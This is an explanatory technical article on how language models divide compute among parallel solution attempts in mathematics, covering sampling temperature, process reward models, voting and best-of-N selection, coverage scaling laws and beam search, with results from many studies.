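# How dividing compute among parallel solution attempts affects the accuracy of language models in mathematics

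## Rollouts, budgets and the search loop

A language model writes the solution to a mathematics problem one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same problem can produce different solutions. More attempts take more computation, but they raise the chance that at least one is right. Researchers call the use of extra computation when a trained model is answering *test-time scaling*. One form of it divides a fixed amount of computation among parallel attempts.

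A *rollout* is one sampled attempt at a problem, and the *rollout budget*, written N, is the number of rollouts allowed. With a budget of 16, a model can write sixteen complete solutions independently. It can also pause after the first few lines of each attempt, drop the ones that look weak and continue from several copies of the ones that look strong. In that kind of search, a rollout is one of the N parallel slots in which the model continues an unfinished solution.

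A better division of the budget can raise accuracy by helping the model write more correct solutions or by making a correct solution easier to pick from the attempts. These two effects are easy to confuse.

### Sampling and temperature

At each position the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If token $i$ has logit $\ell_i$, the model picks it with probability

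$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with logits 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the model picks the first 73% of the time. At 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero the model always takes the likeliest token, and N attempts at a problem collapse into N copies of one solution. (Not always exactly: Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, note that small numerical differences between runs can tip a near-tie between two tokens.)

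Attempts vary because the model computes each token from the text before it, so a single different word early on can lead to a different method. A high temperature increases this variety but also makes the model pick poor tokens more often. Experiments usually use a moderate temperature. *Every Rollout Counts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares several ways to divide a budget, uses 0.8.

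### Process reward models

The model that writes the solutions is the *policy model*. A *partial solution* is the problem followed by the reasoning steps written so far. Most search methods decide which partial solutions get more rollouts by using another model, a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores a partial or complete solution from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be right. An outcome reward model, by contrast, is trained only to predict whether the final answer of a complete solution is correct. Labels for individual steps are much harder to get than labels for an outcome model, which, as *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) explains, can easily be made by sampling solutions and comparing their answers with the known ones.

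One source of step labels is human judgement. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model (PRM) on 800,000 human judgements of single steps and found that it was clearly better than a model trained on labels for final results.

The other source of labels is sampling. A model finishes a partial solution several times, and the label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this procedure. If six of eight continuations arrive at the right answer, the label is 0.75. More continuations give a more accurate label but require more compute. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs eighty continuations to produce ten labels, and *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes Math-Shepherd, an early system of this type, as computationally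 intensive.

Training then fits the PRM's score $f$ to the label $\mu$. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which uses about 200,000 solution attempts, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\mu \log f + (1-\mu)\log(1-f)\right]$$

which is smallest when $f = \mu$. The fraction itself serves as the target, without rounding to "right" or "wrong", so a label near 0.5 pulls the model less strongly in either direction.

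A human judge marks whether a step is valid, while a sampled label records how often one particular model reaches the correct answer from that step. A step with an error can earn a high sampled label if the model tends to notice and fix the error, and a valid step can earn a low one if it leads into algebra that the model usually gets wrong. The chance of reaching the correct answer is closer to what matters for dividing a budget, provided that the policy model resembles the one that produced the labels. Hariri and colleagues point out that when the finished solutions go to a vote, the value of one more continuation also depends on which solutions have already been generated, and a PRM that scores one candidate at a time does not account for this.

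### Coverage and selection

*Coverage*, also written pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N sampled solutions is correct, whether or not anyone can identify which one. To return a single answer, a system needs a *selection rule*. *Majority voting*, also called self-consistency, takes the most frequent final answer. *Weighted voting* adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and takes the answer with the highest total. *Best-of-N* takes the answer of the highest-scoring solution.

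Majority voting, weighted voting and best-of-N can each return a different answer. Suppose that of six solutions, three give the answer 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2; two give 7, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5; and one gives 30, with a score of 0.9. Majority voting returns 12. Weighted voting returns 7, whose total score of 1.1 beats 0.9 for 30 and 0.8 for 12. Best-of-N returns 30. Coverage counts the problem as solved if any of the three answers is right.

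The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers has to be measured, and it can be large. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 solutions to each of 120 competition questions from each of 20 model configurations. The configuration with the best single-attempt accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, was right 75.6% of the time on one attempt. With 80 attempts, it produced at least one correct solution on 91.7% of the questions, but majority voting over the same 80 gave the right answer on only 78.3%. Coverage was therefore about sixteen points higher than single-attempt accuracy, while voting improved accuracy by less than three points. Reporting coverage alone would have greatly overstated the benefit of the extra attempts.

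### The search loop

Wang and colleagues describe the common search methods as a single procedure that takes a policy model, a process reward model (PRM), an allocation rule, a selection rule and a budget of N.

1. Begin with N copies of the problem.
2. Let the policy model add one reasoning step to each partial solution.
3. Move every solution that has reached its end into a finished set. Stop if that set holds N solutions or more, or if the search has reached its limit on steps.
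4. Score each remaining partial solution with the PRM.
5. Apply the *allocation rule*, a function that turns the list of scores into a number of rollouts for each candidate.
6. Put that many copies of each candidate into the next round, and return to step 2. A candidate with zero rollouts disappears.

When the loop stops, the selection rule picks one answer from the finished solutions. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues limit each step to 256 tokens and each solution to 2,048, and they select the final answer by weighted voting.

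Copying a candidate is useful only because sampling is random. Four copies of the same partial solution start the round identical, then diverge as the policy model writes a different next step for each. All four keep everything written before the copy, including any mistakes.

According to Wang and colleagues, the methods "differ solely" in the allocation rule. Independent sampling gives every candidate one rollout, which produces N separate solutions. Beam search divides the budget equally among a few top scorers, and a variant with separate search trees selects the top scorer within each tree. Reward-proportional search gives higher scorers larger shares. Direction-level allocation divides the budget first among distinct approaches, then among the candidates within each. "Solely" is a little strong for actual systems, since direction-level allocation needs an additional model to judge which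 candidates are similar, and independent sampling with majority voting needs no PRM. The claim also covers only methods that fit the loop. Wang and colleagues exclude Monte Carlo tree search and other methods that write trial continuations before committing to a step, because those methods must do much of their sampling in sequence.

Suppose that 16 rollouts are to be divided among four partial solutions, A, B, C and D, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. (A real round with 16 rollouts would often have more candidates.) An even split gives each of them 4. If every score were the exact chance that a continuation ends correctly, the even split would produce 4 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 11.2 correct solutions on average, and putting all 16 rollouts on A would produce 14.4. But PRM scores are estimates. If A contains an error that the PRM missed, putting every rollout on A means that all 16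 continuations start with that error, and the search finds no correct solution unless the policy model corrects it. With an even split, only four continuations would start with the error. It also matters whether A and B use different ideas or the same idea in different words, which the scores don't measure.

The methods above allocate compute to partial solutions, which Hariri and colleagues call prefix-level scaling. In what they call leaf-level scaling, attempts run independently and are compared, if at all, only after they finish. The only decisions left are how many attempts to make and when to stop making them. Leaf-level methods waste tokens finishing attempts that went wrong early. Prefix-level methods can save those tokens, but they can also discard the only partial solution that would have led to the right answer, and later rollouts can't recover it. Dropping a candidate is safe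 only if a test shows that none of its continuations can succeed, which a learned score generally can't guarantee. Most search systems combine the two approaches by running a prefix-level search and then voting over complete solutions.

### Units of budget

Rollouts are the easiest unit to count, but they are a poor measure of the resources a method uses. The alternatives are tokens generated, FLOPs (arithmetic operations the hardware performs), latency (the time a user waits) and dollars. Two methods can use the same amount by one of these measures and differ greatly by another.

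Wang and colleagues tested three allocation rules, each with a budget of 256 rollouts. They used problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions. The policy model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had about one billion parameters, and the PRM had seven billion.

| Allocation rule | Policy model FLOPs | PRM FLOPs | Total FLOPs | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.58 × 10¹⁴ | 2.50 × 10¹⁵ | 2.86 × 10¹⁵ | 345 s |
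| Separate search trees | 3.79 × 10¹⁴ | 2.65 × 10¹⁵ | 3.03 × 10¹⁵ | 253 s |
| Reward-proportional search | 3.88 × 10¹⁴ | 2.72 × 10¹⁵ | 3.11 × 10¹⁵ | 490 s |

The totals lie within 9% of each other, but the slowest rule takes almost twice as long as the fastest. The PRM accounts for about seven-eighths of the arithmetic. Independent sampling with majority voting doesn't use the PRM, so at 256 rollouts it should need roughly an eighth as much arithmetic as any of these searches, if its solutions are of similar length. A chart with rollouts on the horizontal axis doesn't show this difference. Hariri and colleagues ask for total compute to be reported as the sum of generation and evaluation, including tokens that the search later discarded. They would report latency separately, because the durations of stages that run in parallel can't simply be added.

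The length of a rollout varies even more. Wang and colleagues cap a solution at 2,048 tokens. Hariri and colleagues allow reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, up to 81,920 tokens, forty times as many. At the high-effort setting of the open model gpt-oss-20b, 16% of responses reached that limit. The same 64 rollouts can therefore use very different amounts of compute in the two studies.

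The number of submitted answers is also a poor measure of compute. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, gave olympiad problems to the open model gpt-oss-120b. Answering in one shot, the model used an average of 18,385 tokens per problem and solved 56.8%. When three copies of the model discussed each problem and had to agree before submitting, 78.6% of first submissions were correct. The full procedure, including retries, averaged 616,499 tokens per problem, about 34 times as many as answering in one shot.

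Price differences widen the spread further. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) lists GPT OSS 120B at 17,750 tokens per test and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking at 23,050 tokens and $25. If all of those are output tokens, an attempt costs about one cent with GPT OSS 120B, which scored 92.6%, and 58 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 95.6%. The same money therefore buys about fifty attempts from the cheaper model for each one from the more expensive one, but whether those fifty would close the accuracy gap depends on how well a selection rule can choose among their answers.

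### The benchmarks

Three sets of problems recur in this research. MATH contains 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty (Epoch AI, *MATH Level 5*), and MATH-500 is a sample of 500 of them that goes back to Lightman and colleagues. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. It appears in two versions a year, each with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With only 30 questions a year, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues average ten runs on each year's AIME, against five on MATH-500. *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a larger and harder set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, on which the best model of the time scored 60.5%.

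The strongest models have since come close to perfect scores on MATH-500 and AIME. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report from the MathArena evaluation platform, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 97% on AIME 2026. Vals AI no longer runs AIME on new models; the top score in its April 2026 listing, which used the 2024 and 2025 exams, was 98.1%. It has also retired MATH-500, on which the top score was 96.4% (*MATH 500*, 2026). Developers have also moved away from MATH-500, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

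When scores are near the top of the scale, the details of the test can affect them as much as the model does. GPT-5 at its high setting scores 99.4% in Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* and 96.0% in the Vals AI listing, which uses a different sample of 500 problems. The problem has been worse on Omni-MATH, because its answers come in many forms and a language model has to grade them. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) put the leading models at around 85% in January 2026. They also had mathematicians examine 100 cases in which the benchmark's own grader disagreed with GPT-5 mini. The benchmark's grader was wrong in 96.4% of the cases that had no faulty problem or reference answer. Gains of two or three points from a new allocation rule should be interpreted with these differences in samples and grading in mind.

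If a model already solves 97% of a competition's problems, a better allocation rule can raise its score by at most three percentage points. *Beyond Benchmarks* argues that such competitions are now useful for evaluating smaller models and measuring what new methods add. Researchers on allocation use them this way, and most controlled comparisons run small open models. Wang and colleagues' three policy models have between one and three billion parameters. Their PRM is larger than any of these, so some of the gain from search may come from the PRM's knowledge of mathematics, passed on through its scores. A frontier model can't gain accuracy this way, because it has no scorer several times its size.

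## Sampling complete solutions independently

The simplest way to use N rollouts is to sample N complete solutions independently and then choose an answer. This is the baseline for every rule that moves rollouts between partial solutions, and a fair comparison also counts the compute those rules use to run the process reward model (PRM).

### Coverage of one problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on a fraction $p$ of its attempts. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

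$$\text{pass@}N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

On an easy problem with $p = 0.5$, four attempts give 94% coverage and sixteen give 99.998%. On a hard one with $p = 0.01$, sixteen attempts give 15%, 64 give 47% and 256 give 92%. By the same formula, reaching 90% coverage takes 4 attempts at $p = 0.5$, 230 at $p = 0.01$ and about 23,000 at $p = 0.0001$.

In experiments $p$ is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used the standard correction. If a model wrote $M$ solutions to a problem and $C$ of them were correct, the estimate of coverage with $N$ attempts is

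$$1-\binom{M-C}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

which is the chance that N solutions picked at random from the M include a correct one. With two correct solutions out of sixteen, this puts coverage at four attempts at 45%. Using 2/16 as $p$ would give 41%.

### Coverage of a whole benchmark

For a single problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with N. Averages over a benchmark behave differently because the problems differ in difficulty. Take a benchmark on which $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failure is then

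$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

so nine attempts leave 10% of problems unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every problem had $p = 0.5$, which gives the same single-attempt accuracy, nine attempts would leave only 0.2%. The easy problems fall in the first few attempts, and after that nearly all the failures come from problems that the model almost never solves.

Brown and colleagues made this slow growth widely known in 2024. They drew 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama 3 models, including solutions to 128 problems from MATH, and found that coverage $c$ often followed

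$$\log c \approx a N^{b}$$

with $a$ and $b$ both negative. When coverage is close to 1, $-\log c$ is close to the unsolved fraction, so the unsolved fraction itself falls roughly as a power of N. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 82.9% coverage with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000. A hundred times as many attempts cut the unsolved fraction by a factor of eleven, which corresponds to an exponent of about one half. Even Pythia-160M, a very small model that solved 0.27% of the problems on one attempt, reached 57% with 10,000. The fit was not equally good everywhere. Llama-3-8B-Instruct departed from the curve on a set of formal proofs.

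Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the same data. On each of 128 MATH problems, they found the exponential decline that the formula predicts. They then proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $-b$ if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems near $p = 0$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$. The evenly spread benchmark above is the case $b = 1$. A smaller $b$ means that more problems are nearly impossible for the model, so progress is slower. With $b = 0.3$, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved fraction.

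Researchers can therefore forecast coverage with little compute by fitting the distribution of $p$ from a modest number of attempts, then calculating the coverage that a much larger number would achieve. On synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual curve fit. However, the forecast depends on the shape of the distribution below the smallest $p$ that the sample can resolve. If the experiment stops at 1,000 attempts, a problem the model solves once in 50,000 looks the same as an impossible one.

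Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the same power law from a flexible family of difficulty distributions and add two limits. First, coverage levels off at the fraction of problems on which $p$ is above zero. Second, coverage stays below $1-(1-s)^N$, where $s$ is the benchmark's average accuracy, unless all problems are equally hard. The gap can be large. If a model with an average accuracy of 75% had a 75% chance on every problem, five attempts would cover 99.9% of them. If it instead always solved three quarters of the problems and never solved the rest, coverage would stay at 75% however many attempts it made.

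### Why voting stops improving

Coverage turns into accuracy only if the system picks a correct solution. In the MATH experiment by Brown and colleagues, coverage rose by more than fifteen points between 100 and 10,000 attempts, while the best accuracy from voting or a reward model rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The accuracy of majority voting levels off because, as N grows, the share of attempts that give each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. The vote therefore settles on the model's most common answer, even if that answer's probability is below 50%. A correct answer with a probability of 10% eventually wins if every wrong answer is rarer, but even one with a probability of 40% eventually loses if a single wrong answer is more common.

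The table below shows two cases for a problem that a model solves on 40% of attempts. In one, all the wrong attempts give the same answer, and in the other, they all give different answers. Ties are broken at random.

| Attempts | Coverage | Vote correct, wrong answers all the same | Vote correct, wrong answers all different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% | 71% |
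| 15 | 99.95% | 21% | 99.5% |

The two cases have the same single-attempt accuracy and the same coverage, but as attempts are added, voting becomes almost always correct in one and steadily less accurate in the other. Researchers therefore can't determine how well voting works from records that mark each attempt only as right or wrong. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with 12 wrong responses, in which the expected accuracy of voting is 20.5% if they all agree and 97.8% if they all differ.

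As the number of attempts grows, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the fraction of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, which can be lower than the accuracy of a single attempt. Suppose the model solves half the problems 90% of the time, and on the other half is right 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A single attempt scores 65%. A vote over very many attempts scores 50%, because it gets all of the first half right and all of the second half wrong. Bay and Yearick find that the vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts, so a system can stop there and skip the remaining attempts.

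This decline has occurred on real questions, though the clearest case is in science. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on hard science questions. According to figures cited in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. Those questions offered four options, so wrong attempts could be split among only three answers. Competition mathematics usually leaves the answer open, so wrong attempts can be spread across more answers.

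A model's wrong answers to a problem coincide more often when it reasons at length. The Qwen3 models can run with or without a long chain of thought from the same weights, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off while holding everything else fixed. With eight samples per problem, he measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincided. On MATH-500, the rate was 51% with reasoning and 38% without it for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 49% and 30% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Reasoning raised this rate on all five benchmarks at both sizes, and the increase persisted when he compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

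Voting still helps reasoning models about in proportion to their remaining errors, since they have far fewer problems on which most attempts are wrong. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, which raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others.

A better selection rule could fix some of the problems that majority voting gets wrong, but only if at least one sampled response is correct. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured how often this happens, using three models and 150 questions with 16 responses each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and a correct answer was present 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, 43% of cases had a correct answer among the responses. The other 57% had no correct answer to select, so fixing them would require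 new solutions.

### Why best-of-N can get worse

Best-of-N can return a correct answer that only one attempt found, which majority voting almost never does. It can also return a mistake that only one attempt made. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, and the scorer ranks them above nearly all the wrong ones. But 1% of attempts contain an error that the scorer likes better than any correct solution. Best-of-N succeeds when the sample has at least one correct solution and none of these attractive errors, which has probability

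$$0.99^N - 0.69^N$$

Accuracy rises from 30% with one attempt to 88% with ten, then falls to 53% with 64 and 8% with 256. The coverage formula implies that a large enough sample is almost certain to contain both a correct solution and a wrong one that the scorer rates too highly. Majority voting would avoid this error, since an answer with 1% of the votes doesn't win.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's typical error (the root of its mean squared error) on solutions that the model writes, and let $K$ measure how rarely the model writes solutions as good as the ones it is meant to match. For scores between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most of the order of

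$$\frac{K\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good solution. The second grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to include the rare solutions on which the scorer is least reliable. The two balance when N is of the order of $(K\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so halving the scorer's error allows about 1.6 times as many attempts, ignoring the logarithm. The formula is only an upper bound, but Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss does grow with $\sqrt{N}$. They observed the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where accuracy with a general-purpose reward model rose and then fell as N increased, while the score of the chosen solution kept rising.

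The best N is hard to know in advance because it differs from problem to problem. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that doesn't depend on knowing it. The algorithm sets a threshold from the scores in the sample, then accepts a solution with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. This limits the influence of any single extreme score, and the performance guarantee no longer weakens as N grows. However, the algorithm adds a second parameter, which controls how cautious the rule is and has to be tuned. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) takes a more favourable view of best-of-N, judging it by how often its choice beats a competing response. It also offers a variant that provably removes the decline but may be too conservative in practice.

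Checks that accept or reject a solution have a related limit. If a system samples until a solution passes, and 10% of attempts are correct and pass while 5% are wrong and pass, then two thirds of the returned solutions are correct, no matter how many attempts are allowed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines this limit using programs and unit tests. Weaker models wrote a larger share of faulty programs that passed, so some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the tasks that need many attempts are also those on which a passing program is most likely to be faulty. The paper includes no experiments on mathematics, but its argument applies to any check with false positives, including PRMs and language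 models acting as judges, though not formal proof checkers.

### Weighting votes by score

Voting ignores the quality of a solution, and best-of-N ignores agreement among solutions. Weighted voting uses both, and Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, worked out what the weights should be. Let $s$ be the PRM score of a solution, $q$ the model's chance of giving the correct answer to the problem and $m$ the number of different answers in play. The best weight for the solution's vote is

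$$w = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{correct})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

The first term compares how often correct and wrong solutions receive that score. The second depends on how reliable the model is on the problem and is the same for every solution. If the PRM's scores don't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, the first term is zero and all votes have equal weight. This is ordinary majority voting if the second term is positive.

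A low score can make the weight negative, so that a poor solution counts against its own answer. When the weight is the raw PRM score, every extra vote instead adds to its answer's total. In the six-solution example from the previous section, raw scores gave totals of 1.1 for the answer 7 (two solutions), 0.9 for 30 (one) and 0.8 for 12 (three), so 7 won. Subtracting 0.4 from every score changes the totals to 0.3, 0.5 and −0.4, so 30 wins.

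The cut-off between helpful and harmful votes depends on both the policy model and the PRM. Kuang and colleagues set it by trying different values on problems with known answers. On MATH, they used 1,000 such problems and 32 solutions per problem. The table gives accuracy averaged over five policy models.

| PRM | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Raw scores as weights | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
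| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

Changing only the PRM moves best-of-N from 4.4 points below majority voting to 4.7 points above it. Calibrated voting beats both in every row, although with the weakest PRM its advantage over majority voting is only half a point. All three methods use the same 32 solutions, so these gains come entirely from better selection. On MATH-500, averaged over 35 pairs of policy model and PRM, voting with calibrated weights matched the best accuracy of raw-score voting with 21.3% of the compute, not counting the one-time calibration.

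The derivation assumes that a model's wrong attempts are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Althoubi's results suggest that this assumption holds least well for reasoning models. Applying the formula directly, by estimating each of its terms, also did worse than the simple cut-off on most PRMs. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to $q$ being hard to estimate for an individual problem. With most PRMs, their estimates of $q$ were off by more than 0.2 on average.

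Weighting votes by the policy model's own confidence takes less compute, because no second model has to run, but it has done poorly. Althoubi tested seven confidence-weighted rules on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time.

### Three attempts and a judge

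Most of these experiments count samples but leave out the cost of choosing among them. SELF-POT, a benchmark that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measures the cost of every model call in dollars. Its mathematics part has 60 problems, 34 from MathArena's APEX sets and 26 from Omni-MATH, which the researchers fixed before the test runs. Five cheaper reasoning models each answered once, with an allowance of 131,072 tokens. Each model then wrote three candidate solutions, read them all and chose one, with instructions to check the decisive steps and ignore how common an answer was. The judging stage had the same token allowance as one solution.

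The table gives the number of problems solved out of 60 and the average cost per problem. The vote results are recalculated from the same three candidates.

| Model | One attempt | Correct solution among three | Judge | Vote | Cost, one attempt | Cost, three and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46 | 54 | 52 | 50 | $0.051 | $0.176 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 44 | 41 | 41 | $0.175 | $0.618 |
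| GPT-OSS-120B | 32 | 42 | 35 | 34 | $0.026 | $0.096 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31 | 38 | 30 | 31 | $0.048 | $0.156 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 25 | 31 | 27 | 26 | $0.038 | $0.151 |

Using three candidate solutions and a judge raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7), at 3.3 to 3.9 times the cost of one attempt. Four of the five models improved, but no single model's gain was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, even that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved six more problems.

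With one attempt each, 173 of 300 problems were solved. Three attempts produced a correct solution on at least 209, a gain of 36, but the judges submitted a correct one on only 185, which kept a third of that gain. Qwen3-Next kept none of its gain. It wrote a correct solution on 38 problems but submitted correct solutions on only 30, one fewer than it had solved with a single attempt. On the other eight, its judge chose a wrong candidate.

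A judge also adds little accuracy over voting for what it costs. Eight of the 300 sets of candidates were missing because requests to the models never finished. On the other 292, the judges picked 185 correct answers, or 186 if the system falls back on the first available candidate when the judge makes no usable choice. Voting picked 182. The 95% interval for the difference between 186 and 182 includes zero. A second grading program counted 194 and 189 correct answers, respectively. Dropping the judge saved 12% to 21% of the cost.

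Development results had led the researchers to expect more from judging. On 16 development problems, voting over three samples scored 56%, compared with 63% for a single attempt. On five contested problems where at least one sample was correct, the judge recovered a correct answer four times and voting did so once. The judge's advantage almost disappeared on the 60 test problems. In another development run, on seven hard problems with eight samples each, voting accuracy peaked at four samples while coverage kept rising, which fits the account of voting given above.

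Yang and colleagues also compared the cheaper models with a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, which solved 57 of the 60 problems at $0.103 each. The best system using the cheaper models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a judge, solved 52 at $0.176, and Flash with a vote solved 50 at $0.144. At those prices, the single attempt by Opus 5.5 was cheaper and more accurate. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, which lowers the cost of Flash to $0.088 with a judge and $0.072 with a vote. Flash with a vote then costs 30% less than Opus 5.5 but solves seven fewer problems.

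## Beam search and separate search trees

Voting and judging can only select from the solutions in the sample, and on hard problems the sample often has no correct one. Beam search is meant to change which solutions are in the sample by dropping the weaker partial solutions after each step and giving their rollouts to the stronger ones.

### One round of beam search

Beam search has two settings: the budget N and the number of rollouts M that each surviving candidate receives. The number of survivors is then K = N/M. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, candidate $i$ receives

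$$B_i = \begin{cases} M & \text{if its score is among the top } K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the running example, 16 rollouts are available for four partial solutions, A, B, C and D, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. With M = 8, only A and B survive, and each gets 8 rollouts. The policy model writes a next step for each of the 16 copies, the PRM scores the results, and the best two survive to the next round. If the scores were exact, this allocation would produce 8 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.8 = 13.6 correct solutions on average, compared with 11.2 for an even split and 14.4 for giving all 16 rollouts to A.

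M controls how concentrated the search is. At M = 1 every candidate survives, which is independent sampling. At M = N only the top scorer survives. (Papers often call M the "beam width", but some use that term for the number of survivors.)

Both survivors of the next round can descend from A. If the copies of A and B are equally good and their PRM scores differ only by chance, the best two of the 16 come from the same parent with probability 7/15, or 47%. After four rounds, the chance that A and B both still have descendants in the search is $(8/15)^4$, about 8%. The survivors therefore tend to share most of their text, even when neither line of work was better than the other.

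### Scores from a PRM and scores from likelihood

An older form of beam search needs no second model. It scores a partial solution by the likelihood that the policy model itself assigns to the text. For a problem $x$ and tokens $a_1,\dots,a_t$, the score is

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(a_i \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy model's probability for the next token. This measures how typical the text is of the model, and a common mistake can be more typical than the correct step. A PRM can rank an unusual step first if it recognises the step as correct, but it can also give a high score to text with some superficial feature that went with correct solutions in its training data. Likelihood-scored search therefore fails where the policy model's habits are wrong, and PRM-scored search fails where the PRM is wrong. Results for one don't carry over to the other. The experiments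 below all use PRMs, while the theory at the end of the section is about likelihood.

### Beam search against independent sampling

The standard comparison comes from Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. Their policy model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and they tested it on 500 MATH problems with budgets of up to 256 solutions. They first tried a PRM trained on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues, but even best-of-N picked solutions that this PRM had wrongly scored highly. They suspected the cause was a mismatch between the labeled solutions, which GPT-4 had written, and PaLM 2's, so they trained a PRM on continuations sampled from their own model.

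Beam search ran for at most 40 rounds, with M either fixed at 4 or set to $\sqrt{N}$. Snell and colleagues use "best-of-N" to mean independent sampling followed by weighted voting. Beam search also ended with weighted voting, so any difference in accuracy came from the solutions that each method produced.

Beam search clearly outperformed independent sampling at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets it often did worse. To find out why, the researchers sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the policy model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then compared the methods at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

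| Difficulty group | Beam search (M = 4) compared with independent sampling |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (easiest) | Accuracy falls as the budget grows; independent sampling shows no such fall |
| 3 and 4 | Beam search is consistently better |
| 5 (hardest) | Neither makes much progress |

On problems of medium difficulty, correct solutions are rare enough that guidance helps the model reach one. On easy problems, most attempts are already right, so search can improve accuracy only slightly, and it can still produce bad solutions by selecting steps that the PRM scores too highly. As examples of this failure, Snell and colleagues found solutions that ended in repetitive steps with almost no content and others that were only one or two steps long.

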